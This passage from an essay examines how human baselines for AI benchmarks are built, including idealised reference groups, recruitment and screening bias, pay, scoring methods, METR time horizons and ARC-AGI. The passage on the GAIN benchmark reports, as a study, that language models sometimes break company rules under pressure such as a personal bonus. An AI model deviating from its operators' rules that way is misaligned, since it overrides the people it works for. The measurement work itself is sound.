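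Native speakers may be more likely to explain too much, yet aviation authorities often exempt them from the English test. The survey is weaker evidence than the recordings because older Korean pilots and controllers had a motive to criticise the new language rules, which threatened their jobs. Davies was sceptical about relying on the opinions of people without linguistic training and asked, "are they thinking straight?" Elder and colleagues replied that language experts have no monopoly on straight thinking. The recordings don't show how common such mistakes are among native speakers, but they are a good reason to test everyone who uses the radio.

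### The case against an idealised group

The objection to using an idealised group as a baseline can be set out in three steps:

1. The label names a real group whose members differ in how well they do the task.
2. The benchmark credits the whole group with the performance of its best members.
3. Therefore, a model or learner who falls short of the benchmark has not fallen short of the group, and may have fallen short of nobody in it.

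How much the members of a reference group differ depends on the task. Native speakers of English differ so little on simple spoken English that a researcher could test a few dozen and report a fairly meaningful "native-speaker score". They differ much more on essays, lectures and legal documents, so a single score for those tasks would be less meaningful.

If one native speaker were the best at everything, the benchmark would be very demanding, but it would describe a real person. The claim that nobody meets it holds only if the best performances come from different people. For example, suppose three lawyers with different specialities take the hypothetical contract-law benchmark, which has 25 questions on each of four topics.

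| | Forming a contract | Shipping | Employment | Consumer sales | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping lawyer | 19 | 24 | 12 | 15 | 70 |
| Employment lawyer | 18 | 11 | 24 | 17 | 70 |
| Consumer lawyer | 20 | 12 | 14 | 24 | 70 |
| Best score on each topic | 20 | 24 | 24 | 24 | 92 |

Three lawyers could each score 70 on a test while an "expert" assembled from the best score on each topic would get 92. A model that scored 80 would beat every lawyer but fall short of this "expert". MMLU's expert estimate similarly combines different people's strengths.

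A team of the three lawyers could score 92 if each answered the questions in their own speciality and the consumer lawyer also answered those on forming a contract. For a law firm that can pass each question to the right colleague, 92 may be the most useful comparison. But if the developer uses it, they should call it a team score and test an actual team, because its members might disagree about who should answer which questions.

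### Davies's defence of the native speaker

Davies (2011) would accept much of this objection and still keep the native speaker. *Does Language Testing Need the Native Speaker?* distinguishes the grammar in an individual's head, the grammar a community shares, and the general human capacity for language. Schools and examiners care about the community's grammar, which they idealise as the standard language. The native speaker is a "stand-in" for that ideal, so it doesn't matter that real native speakers fall short of it.

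Even children who grow up speaking English have to learn the standard language at school, so they and foreign learners are working towards the same goal. Davies concludes that a foreign learner could control the standard language as well as a native speaker does. He rejects the "fundamental difference hypothesis", which holds that adults learn a second language in a fundamentally different way from children learning their first.

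Davies is right that a standard can be useful even if nobody meets it completely. Hardly anyone can spell every word in a dictionary, but it is a good standard for spelling because people can look up the answer. If the native speaker merely stands in for the standard language, an examiner could likewise consult descriptions of that language directly. The linguist Henry Widdowson, whom Kremmel and colleagues quote, agreed that a standard is helpful but added that "you do not need native speakers to tell you what it is".

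The label also encourages people to assume that real native speakers meet the standard. Flemish universities and aviation authorities exempt native speakers from tests on that assumption. The *Open letter to the Council Of Europe regarding the Common European Framework* (2025) complains that job advertisements for language teachers still equate C2 with "native-level". Its 589 signatories, many of them language teachers, have an interest in the matter, but they are right that such advertisements can exclude a highly qualified foreign teacher while admitting a native speaker who writes badly.

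Isaacs and Rose (2021), in *Redressing the balance in the native speaker debate*, take a position between Davies and the critics who want to abolish the term "native speaker". They accept that the standard form of a language is hard to define, especially for English, which people use worldwide. But an examiner needs some standard to mark against, and the replacement terms that reformers have suggested also have problems. Isaacs and Rose therefore recommend clearer terms, more attention to what people can do with the language, and scoring systems that leave nativeness out "when inappropriate".

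Their advice requires examiners to decide when nativeness is relevant. It probably is when an intelligence service wants an agent to pass as a local, because the agent's life may depend on the accent. But a hospital hiring a doctor only needs to know whether patients will understand the doctor and answer the doctor's questions, and it can test that without comparing anyone with a native speaker.

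An ideal is therefore acceptable as a declared standard if whoever sets it describes the required performance and admits that it is an ideal. It can't be a human baseline, because a baseline has to come from people who took the test. Critics can challenge a declared standard for asking too much or leaving something out, and a baseline for its sample or measurements. When a developer presents an ideal as a baseline, readers can't tell which criticisms apply.

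### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* defines artificial general intelligence as AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both "versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of their abilities. The tests follow the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into broad abilities such as reasoning, memory and processing speed. The results produce an "AGI Score" from 0% to 100%, where 100% signifies AGI.

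The theory itself suggests that few adults are strong in everything. Psychologists identified the abilities by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together, and they could separate memory from reasoning only because some people are better at one than at the other. A well-educated adult may have an excellent vocabulary and a poor memory for numbers.

Suppose a battery covers ten abilities and sets the required level for each at a score that 80% of well-educated adults reach. If the abilities were unrelated, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of those adults would reach the required level in all ten. If the abilities were perfectly related, 80% would. Real abilities are partly related, so the true share would be somewhere in between, and finding it would require giving the whole battery to a sample of well-educated adults. Most of the group may therefore fail the standard as a whole, even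 if the level required for each ability looks modest.

The definition is reasonable as a declared standard. It replaces a vague idea with a set of tests that critics can examine, and a system that scored 100% would meet a demanding and fairly broad list of requirements. But the definition does not imply that typical graduates score 100%, or that a system that scores 60% has 60% of a graduate's abilities.

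People can also use the label "well-educated adult" to make weaker claims. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he compared the claim with five families of definitions and found that only definitions based on task performance supported it. The family that includes *A Definition of AGI* did not, because it requires breadth and the systems had serious gaps. The claim uses the same reference group as that definition, but with "many tasks" in place of breadth. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself, so another reader might classify some definitions differently, but the difference between "many" and "all" tasks doesn't depend on the scoring.

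### The expert

"Expert" can refer to a qualification or to a level of performance. If researchers define contract-law experts as lawyers with ten years in practice, they can recruit some, test them and report their scores, even if the scores are disappointing. Defining experts as people who give correct and complete legal advice begins to set a performance standard, and researchers then need a cut score to decide which results count as expert.

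Mixing the two definitions can raise a baseline without anyone answering a question better, because the test is used to decide who is an expert and those experts are then used to interpret the test. Suppose a developer tests a large group of practising lawyers, whose scores again average 70 with a standard deviation of 10. The developer expects experts to do better, decides that lawyers below 70 were "not really experts" and removes them. The average of those who remain is about 78, so a model that scored 73 goes from three points above the lawyers' average to about five points below the "expert" average.

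A developer may have good reasons to compare against 78 or even 92. The honest way to do so is to set a cut score for such an expert and report the practising lawyers' average of 70 separately, so that readers can see both how high the standard is and how far those lawyers are from it.

### The always-attentive driver

Engineers who assess self-driving cars also use an idealised reference. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has compared its cars with a computer model of a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the danger. The model's reaction times come from data on real people, but its constant attention is idealised, because real drivers get tired, look at their phones and sometimes drink.

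The model is a declared standard, and it is specified more precisely than the native speaker was. The engineers can state how quickly it reacts and how hard it brakes, and they can put it and the car through the same simulated emergency. If the car avoids a collision that the model could not, it has done better than an attentive person would have in that situation.

Finding out whether the car is safer than today's drivers requires their crash rate on similar roads, including those who were drunk or looking at their phones. A car might react a little more slowly than the ideal driver in every simulated emergency and still crash much less often than real drivers.

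## Recruiting and screening the people who take the test

A benchmark developer has to persuade people to take a test, whereas crash statistics include careless drivers whether or not they agreed to take part in a study. On a legal benchmark, the lawyers who agree, qualify and finish may score quite differently from lawyers in general, and every stage of recruitment can raise or lower the baseline.

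### Finding people to test

Recruitment starts with a sampling frame, the list from which a study draws its participants. For the contract-law benchmark, the official register of licensed lawyers would be a good frame, though it includes some people who keep a licence but no longer practise, and they would probably lower the average score. The alumni list of a famous law school would raise it. A freelancing website is cheaper than either, but its effect is hard to predict because some lawyers there can't find other work and others are contract specialists who prefer to work for themselves.

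In a probability sample, everyone on the list has a known chance of selection, usually through a random draw. A convenience sample consists of whoever is easiest to reach. The "demographically representative" sample that *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends could be either, since a developer can fill quotas for age, sex and region with volunteers from an online panel. Such quotas have the same weakness as post-stratification. People who sign up to take tests online may well be better at tests than neighbours of the same age and sex, which would make the baseline too high.

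A random draw helps only if the people drawn agree to take part. The error from refusals is the share who decline multiplied by the difference in average score between those who take part and those who decline. Suppose the developer invites 1,000 randomly chosen lawyers, and the 40 who accept average 70. If the other 960 would have averaged 65, the baseline is 0.96 × 5 = 4.8 points too high. With 600 acceptances and the same difference, the error would be only 2 points. If the developer reports how many people they invited, readers can judge how large this error might be.

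### Deciding who may take part

Screening is legitimate when it checks whether someone belongs to the reference population. For example, the developer can ask lawyers for a licence number, or require that they have advised on a contract in the past two years. Neither rule depends on how well they do on the test. The second will probably raise the average score, but the developer can label the baseline "lawyers who have recently advised on contracts".

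Screening on the performance being measured is different, because it removes people who belong to the population and happen to be bad at the task. Removing every lawyer who scored below 70 raised the average from 70 to about 78 in the earlier example. For any normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of the upper half is

μ + σ√(2/π) ≈ μ + 0.8σ

so the rule "above the median only" always adds 0.8 standard deviations. It also shrinks the spread to about 0.6σ, here 6 points instead of 10, which makes the inflated baseline look more precise.

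Most developers would not screen on the test itself, but many give applicants a short qualifying quiz. If quiz and test scores correlate at r, admitting only the top half of quiz-takers raises the test average by 0.8rσ. With a correlation of 0.6, the lawyers' average rises from 70 to about 75, again above the model's 73.

SuperGLUE, a set of ten English language-understanding tasks from 2019, used different rules to screen crowd workers for different tasks. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) describes where the benchmark's human scores came from. For the task called RTE, which asks whether one statement follows from another, workers first labelled 20 practice examples and had to get at least 65% right to continue. For six other tasks, they had to complete five practice assignments and score at or above the median of all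 the workers.

The 65% rule is fairly mild. RTE has two possible answers, so someone guessing at random has about a 13% chance of passing by getting at least 13 of the 20 right. A worker who is right 90% of the time would almost never fail, but about one in ten workers with a true accuracy of 75% would. The median rule excludes roughly half the workers, however good they are. Even if everyone had scored between 95% and 100% during practice, it would have rejected those nearer 95%.

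The median rule inflated the human scores on those six tasks, by an amount that depends on how much the workers differed. SuperGLUE also combined five workers' answers by majority vote, which affected the scores separately. The inflation from selection makes the leading systems' wins more impressive. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the best of the five top-ranked systems scored 92.4 against 89.0 for the selected workers, and unselected workers would probably have done worse. Selection alone could explain the workers' small leads on two other tasks, where they scored 100 and the best systems scored 99.4 and 98.6.

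Some skills have no licence or diploma, so a developer may have to test applicants for them. The developer can reduce the problems this causes by setting a fixed pass mark before anyone applies, using questions that aren't in the benchmark, and stating the rule in the group's label, as in "workers who got 65% of practice items right".

### Pay and effort

Unlike candidates for a licence, volunteers who take a benchmark gain nothing from a good score. In *Low Examinee Effort in Low-Stakes Assessment* (2005), the psychologists Steven Wise and Christine DeMars reviewed earlier research and linked low motivation to substantially lower scores. If volunteers stop trying halfway through a test, their scores understate what they can do, and the human baseline is too low.

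Declerck and colleagues suspect that poor pay had this effect on several language benchmarks. The six median-rule tasks paid $23.75 an hour. ReCoRD, a reading task that also became part of SuperGLUE, paid its 2,257 crowd workers an average of $3.60, and their score of 91.7 was nearly five points below the best system's. The first SQuAD, another reading benchmark, offered $9 an hour and advised workers to answer five questions in two minutes. At 24 seconds and about six cents per question, few workers would read a difficult paragraph twice.

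These comparisons do not isolate the effect of pay, because the tasks also differed in difficulty and in how workers were selected. To measure that effect, a developer would have to randomly assign similar people to different pay rates. Pay also affects who applies. A lawyer who normally charges several hundred dollars an hour is unlikely to accept twenty, so a low rate may attract mainly lawyers who are short of work or who enjoy tests. A bonus for each correct answer encourages effort but may put off people who expect to do badly, which would also raise the baseline.

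### Removing careless answers

Many researchers add attention checks, such as a question that tells the participant to choose the second option. Anyone who picks another option was probably not reading. Researchers also look for answers given faster than a person could read the question. Removing such data usually raises the average score, and if the careless participants are otherwise like everyone else, the result is closer to what the whole group can do.

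People often stop trying because they find a test hard. Suppose 20 of 100 lawyers rush through the contract-law questions and average 40, when they would have averaged 60 if they had tried. The other 80 average 72.5.

| Treatment of the 20 who rushed | Average |
|---|---|
| Keep their scores | 66.0 |
| Remove them | 72.5 |
| Their scores if they had tried | 70.0 |

Keeping the people who rushed makes the baseline four points too low, and removing them makes it two and a half points too high. The developer can't observe the true average of 70, but can report the other two averages to give readers a range. Comparing those who rushed with the rest on something recorded before the test, such as years in practice, also helps. If those who rushed had much less experience, removing them probably excluded some people with low ability as well as low effort.

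The safest attention checks require no knowledge of the subject, such as an instruction to choose the second option. Even an "easy" question about contract law partly tests ability, so a weak lawyer may fail it while paying attention. Fast answers are a less clear sign of inattention, because an expert may recognise a familiar problem after one line.

People who quit cause a similar error. Suppose 60 lawyers start the test and the 40 who finish average 70. If the 20 who left would have averaged 61, the average for all 60 would have been 67, so the baseline is three points too high. Quitting can also lower a baseline if the busiest and most successful lawyers are the first to leave. The developer can judge which is more likely by comparing the two groups' scores on the first twenty questions.

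### The workers in GAIN

GAIN, a benchmark from the Japanese company CyberAgent, tests how language models decide when a company rule conflicts with a business goal. In one scenario, a large customer threatens to cancel unless the company adds a feature, but the company has a rule against customising its product. The model can comply with the rule, deviate from it or escalate the decision to a superior. With a language model's help, Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami (2026) wrote 50 such situations for each of four fields: hiring, customer support, advertising and finance. Each situation appears once by itself and five times with an added pressure to break the rule, such as a personal bonus, for a total of 1,200 scenarios.

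Kawarada and colleagues first had three crowd workers rate every scenario for plausibility, clarity and how much of a dilemma it posed. A separate group supplied the human baseline. Its members had to be at least 23 and have work experience, and they could not be students or full-time homemakers. The task included hidden dummy scenarios that told workers which action to select, and the researchers discarded all the answers of anyone who got one wrong. The workers saw the same instructions as the models but answered by pressing a button. Seven people judged each of the 1,200 scenarios, producing 8,400 decisions.

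The age and work rules are membership screening, which suits a claim about working people in general. They suit the finance scenarios less well, because the natural comparison there is with people who know financial rules. Kawarada and colleagues acknowledge that specialists facing real consequences might decide differently. The attention checks are well chosen, since following an instruction requires no business judgement. However, the paper doesn't report how many workers took part or were excluded, so readers can't tell how much the checks changed the results. A few very active workers may also have made many of the 8,400 decisions, which would make the total weaker evidence about people in general.

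The workers disagreed a great deal. Their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.11, on a scale where 1 means judges always agree and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict. Kawarada and colleagues took this as a sign that the scenarios are real dilemmas, and compared each model with the spread of human choices instead of with a correct answer. Careless clicking would also produce a low alpha. But workers who clicked at random would choose each action a third of the time, and these workers complied in 71.8% of the scenarios without added pressure, so they must mostly have been reading the scenarios.

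Some careless workers may still have passed the checks. If one in ten clicked at random, they would add about 3.3 percentage points to the rate at which people broke the rules, a large part of the 10.9% recorded without added pressure. This would matter less to GAIN's main finding that people broke the rule 20.1% of the time when they stood to gain personally, compared with 0.6% to 4.0% for leading models such as GPT-5.

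### Timing scarce experts at METR

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, needs people who are much harder to find. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it, and expresses a model's ability as a "time horizon", the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed 50% of the time. The experts' completion times are the human baseline, and any error in them changes every model's horizon.

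METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the contractors it hires as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' relevant experience on average. Most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and it asks them to work as quickly as possible. How they are paid can affect their times. People paid by the hour have a reason to work slowly, while people paid a fixed fee for each attempt have a reason to give up early.

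METR's participants are probably faster than typical professionals because of their elite education, but they lack the background knowledge that someone has of a project they work on every day. For this reason, METR thinks its times probably overstate what an expert would need in an ordinary job, and compares its participants to new employees or freelancers. A "two-hour task" may take a long-standing member of the team much less than two hours.

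For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts and leaves out the failures. (The geometric mean of three times is the cube root of their product, and a single very slow attempt affects it less than it would an ordinary average.) Suppose five engineers try a task. Three finish in 2, 3 and 4.5 hours, and two give up after 8. The geometric mean of the three successes is 3 hours. If the other two would have needed at least 8 hours each, the geometric mean for all five would be at least 4.4 hours. Timing only the successes underestimates how long the task takes a typical member of the group, so a model that solves it gets too little credit.

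ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which makes sense because an error that stretches all the human times by the same proportion leaves the doubling time unchanged. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the longest tasks would look too short compared with the others, and recent progress would look slower than it was.

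Long tasks also have the fewest measurements. Having three experts each work on a 40-hour task takes 120 hours, and at a hypothetical $100 an hour, twenty such tasks would cost $240,000. For tasks without reliable completion times, METR uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the times for long tasks are more often guesses. By then Claude Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take over eight hours, so METR was relying on its weakest human data to tell the best models apart. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

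METR responded in November 2026 with a new set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these capabilities as also "getting harder to measure". The new set includes much longer tasks, but most of its human times are estimates, according to the news report *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Like MMLU's 89.8%, these estimates are not a human baseline.

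METR also added open-ended tasks that have no answer a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes one in which models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. Timing people would help little here, since someone can finish a bad design quickly. There are few such tasks so far, and METR's Matt Putz called them "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", in remarks Faisal quotes from *MIT Technology Review*.

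### How many people, and how many items

Even a perfectly recruited sample gives an average that depends on which people happened to be in it. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If the developer repeated the study many times with new lawyers and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the average for all lawyers. The interval extends on either side of the sample average by

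t × s/√n

where s is the standard deviation of the scores, n is the number of people, and t is a multiplier of about 2 that is slightly larger for small samples. With a standard deviation of 10 points, ten lawyers give 2.26 × 10/√10, or about ±7 points. A hundred give about ±2. Because of the square root, halving the interval takes roughly four times as many people.

For the original forty lawyers, the interval is ±3.2 points, or 66.8 to 73.2, so the model's score of 73 is just inside it. The developer can say that the model beat the average of these forty lawyers, but should be more careful about claiming that it beat the average of all lawyers.

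The questions are also a sample. The benchmark has 100 of the thousands that someone could ask about contract law, and a different 100 might have been easier. If the share of lawyers who answer correctly has a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, the same formula gives 1.98 × 20/√100, or about ±4 points, for the choice of questions. The two sources of uncertainty are independent, so the developer can combine the two margins by squaring them, adding the squares and taking the square root.

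| Lawyers tested | Uncertainty from the choice of lawyers | With the choice of 100 questions included |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±7.2 | ±8.2 |
| 40 | ±3.2 | ±5.1 |
| 100 | ±2.0 | ±4.4 |
| 1,000 | ±0.6 | ±4.0 |

Once the developer has recruited a hundred lawyers, writing new questions would help more than recruiting more lawyers. When a model and the lawyers answer the same questions, some of the uncertainty from the choice of questions cancels out in the comparison, because an easy set raises both scores. Some remains, because questions that are easy for lawyers may not be easy for the model.

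The selected workers' score of 89.0 on BoolQ came from only 100 questions. Their combined answer to each was either right or wrong, so the standard error is √(0.89 × 0.11/100), or 3.1 points, and the 95% confidence interval is about ±6 points. The best system's lead of 3.4 points is well within that margin.

The choice of tasks can greatly change METR's estimates. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its horizon estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed. According to Cotra, the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours, ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's intervals treat the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis included the uncertainty in those times, which widened the intervals by 14%.

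None of these intervals accounts for biased recruitment. If nearly all the lawyers invited decline, and the hundred who volunteer are on average five points better than those who declined, the estimate will be almost five points too high. The developer would still report an interval of only ±2 around it. Testing a thousand volunteers of the same kind would narrow the interval but would not reduce the bias.

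## Scoring people and models on the same terms

After the lawyers have answered the contract-law questions, the developer still has to combine their answers into one human score. Suppose each lawyer has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others. The same answers then give four different scores, depending on how the developer combines them.

| Way of combining the answers | Score | Question it answers |
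|---|---|---|
| Average of individuals | 70% | How well does one lawyer do? |
| Majority of three | 78% | How well do three lawyers do if they vote? |
| Majority of five | 84% | How well do five lawyers do if they vote? |
| At least one of three | 97% | Does anyone in a group of three know the answer? |

A majority of three is right when all three lawyers are right (0.7³ = 0.343) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441), for a total of 78%. At least one is right unless all three are wrong, so the score for at least one right answer is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%. A model that scored 73% would be above the average lawyer's 70% but below a panel of three.

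The average is the relevant score for a client who consults one lawyer. A developer can use the 97% to check that people can answer the questions at all, but a client could not rely on it, because someone would have to recognise the one right answer among three.

Voting helps less in practice, because people tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose each lawyer has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half the questions and a 50% chance on the other half. The individual average is still 70%, but a majority of three now scores 74%, a majority of five 75%, and "at least one of three" 94%. If all the lawyers know the answers to the same 70 questions out of 100 and no others, every method gives 70%. Voting can also lower accuracy: on a trick question that only 30% of lawyers get right, a majority of three is right 22% of the time.

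Some benchmarks mix these methods. On most SuperGLUE tasks the human score comes from a majority vote, but on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it is an average of individual scores. Tedeschi and colleagues point out in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* that the first SQuAD used a third method, comparing one worker's answer with those of the other workers. Any disagreement counted as a human error, so the human score was probably too low.

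### Human scores on the ARC-AGI benchmarks

Different human scores can be far apart on the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which test how well people and AI systems solve unfamiliar puzzles. In ARC-AGI-1, the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) had about ten crowd workers try each of 400 puzzles, with up to three attempts per puzzle. The average success rate was 64.2%, but 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person.

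Their data also show that people's errors are correlated. The average success rate on the first attempt was 47.8%. If errors had been independent and all the puzzles equally hard, fewer than one of the 400 puzzles would have gone unsolved, but about 17 did.

LeGris and colleagues distinguish performance from competence. They treat the average score as a measure of how workers perform at a particular rate of pay, and the 98.8% of puzzles that at least one person solved as evidence of what people are able to do. That is a fair reading, but the 98.8% depends on how many people tried each puzzle. As they acknowledge, it would probably rise if a thousand people did, whereas the average would stay about the same. A developer who reports the share solved by at least one person therefore also has to report how many people tried each puzzle.

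*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of score to select puzzles. It tested candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public and kept only those that at least two people had solved. People can therefore solve 100% of the benchmark in the sense that at least two people solved each puzzle. But people succeeded in only 75% of attempts when the results are averaged by puzzle, and in 66% when all attempts at individual test grids are pooled.

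The rule is also harder to pass for puzzles that fewer people tried, and the number of people per puzzle ranged from two to ten. If each person has a 30% chance of solving a puzzle, the puzzle has an 85% chance of passing when ten people try it but only a 9% chance when two do.

Whether AI has overtaken people on ARC-AGI-2 depends on whether it is compared with the average person or with people collectively. In May 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, far below both. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 2026 the winner of the yearly ARC Prize competition had reached 91.25% on the competition's private puzzles. That is well above the average person's score but below the 100% that people reached collectively.

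### Counting moves in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games. Players get no instructions and have to discover the controls and the goal. According to the benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 486 people tried 414 candidate games, with ten people on each, and a game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. For many games, six or more people did.

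The score depends on the number of moves. If the human baseline for a level is h moves and the model takes a, its score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and an upper limit on each game's score prevents fast play on a few levels from making up for unfinished ones.

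The baseline h is the "upper median" number of moves among the people who completed the level. Suppose five of ten players finish a level, in 20, 25, 30, 45 and 60 moves. The baseline is 30. Under the formula, the two fastest players would each score 132%, the maximum for a level. The third would score 100%, the other two finishers would score 44% and 25%, and the five who didn't finish would score 0%. The average across all ten players would be about 43%. A model that scores 100% has matched the median finisher, which is considerably better than the typical player on this level.

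At launch, the baseline was stricter: the second-best result among the ten players, as the news site The Decoder reported at the time. With the same five finishers, that baseline would be 25 moves, so a model that took 50 would score 25% instead of 36%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the old baseline rewarded luck, since one unlucky early choice could ruin a good player's score. The old rule also capped each level at 100%, so a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still finished below 100%. The change was reasonable, but it shows that the performance required for a "human level" score of 100% can change even when the human results stay the same.

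People may also have been able to finish in fewer moves. The foundation paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed, so they had little reason to save moves.

The best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it. It used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. Faisal reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since scored 100% with the more favourable software.

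The 62.7% score is hard to interpret because the formula combines failure with inefficiency. A model could score 62.7% by finishing every level with about 26% more moves than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on some levels and failing the rest. Reporting the share of levels completed alongside the score would remove the ambiguity.

### Conditions to match or report

The two GPT-6 Astra scores came from the same model playing the same games under different conditions. On the contract-law benchmark, a developer could make the comparison unfair in many ways without changing any questions.

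| Condition | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Only the model's prompt names the country whose law applies |
| Examples | The model sees five solved questions first and the lawyers see none |
| Time | The lawyers have 90 seconds a question and the model has an hour |
| Attempts | The model's best answer of three counts, but the lawyers answer once |
| Tools | Only the model can search the statutes |
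| Partial credit | Half-right answers earn half a point for the lawyers and nothing for the model |
| Skipped questions | The lawyers leave blanks where the model guesses |

In the ARC-AGI-1 study, people averaged 47.8% after one attempt and 60.2% after two. One of the best AI systems at the time scored 42.0% with two attempts. People led it by about 18 points when both had two attempts, but comparing its score with people's first attempts would have put the lead at only about 6 points.

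Skipped questions also need a stated scoring rule. In the same study, 242 of 946 people quit before finishing. LeGris and colleagues calculated that the average of 64.2% would have been 55.9% if these people had failed every puzzle they skipped, and 68.9% if they had solved them all. They consider both assumptions unrealistic, but the range shows how much the missing answers could affect the average.

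People and models should also answer the same items. On BoolQ, the SuperGLUE workers answered 100 questions, about 3% of the test set, while the systems answered all of it. If the 100 were easier than the rest, the human score was too high. The developer can easily avoid this by also reporting the model's score on the 100 questions that people answered.

### When equal conditions are unfair

Testing people and models under identical conditions can still favour one side. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) gave AI systems 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 with web access and 46 without. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the leading models have memorised much of the physics literature. One of the problems would be impossible for a physicist who couldn't look up a particular paper to learn what the notation means. A ban on searching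 would therefore mostly penalise the physicist, even though it applied to both sides.

In ARC-AGI-3, the usual conditions were arguably unfair to the models. A harness is the software that passes a model information about the game and carries out its moves. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. An alternative, the "provider adapter", also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that similar settings tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its argument is sound because the human players could remember their earlier reasoning between moves.

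The foundation has good reason to be wary of custom harnesses, because their designers can build knowledge of the games into them. In its tests, a harness made by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. The provider adapter retains a model's own reasoning without adding any knowledge of the game, so it is a closer match to human memory than a harness with strategies for particular games.

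A comparison has to use the same harness throughout, whichever one the developer prefers. After GPT-6 Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9%, which came from a different harness, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a correction of the site's own coverage, gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%.

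People also see the games as pictures, whereas models receive grids of numbers. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) identifies perception, more than planning, as the main obstacle for models in ARC-AGI-3. The foundation disagrees because models have solved some games in the existing format with the right harness. This shows that the format doesn't make the games impossible, but it could still make them harder, as it surely would for a person playing from a table of 4,096 numbers.

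One solution is to test models under several conditions and report all the results. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) does this for a set of puzzles similar to ARC-AGI-1. It compares people with models that received the puzzles as text or as images, with and without programming tools.

A developer who can test under only one set of conditions should choose the set that fits the claim they want to make. A law firm that wants to know whether lawyers or a model give better advice should let both use whatever they would have at work, even if their tools differ. A researcher who wants to compare reasoning should give both sides the same information, in a form that each can readily use.

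### Wrong answer keys

Mistakes in the answer key, the list of answers that the benchmark counts as correct, lower the scores of the most able people the most. Suppose the contract-law questions have four options each, and the key is wrong on six of the 100. A strong lawyer who knows 95% of the answers would lose nearly all of those six points and score about 89. A weak lawyer who knows half the answers would lose three points but gain about one by choosing the same wrong options as the key, and would score 48, a net loss of only two points.

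Tedeschi and colleagues found answer-key errors in SuperGLUE. One BoolQ passage states that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question asks whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the answer marked correct is yes. A careful reader would answer no and be marked wrong, while a system trained on thousands of similar questions might be marked right because it can pick up patterns in the data unrelated to the passage.

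On very hard benchmarks, the people who write the answer key may make more mistakes than the best models. Chandra and colleagues at first marked GPT-6 Astra wrong on several more of the 50 physics problems. After consulting the experts who wrote those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with the model's. They also found that two problems left a convention unspecified, so they changed the grading to accept each of the conventions the models had used. With 50 problems, each mistake in the key lowers a correct solver's score by two percentage points.

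TheoPhysEval has no human baseline, and its statement that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less is an estimate. The experts' mistakes in the original answer key show a risk in using human baselines on material this difficult. If a second group of physicists had taken the test and been scored with that key, the best of them would have lost points for correct answers.

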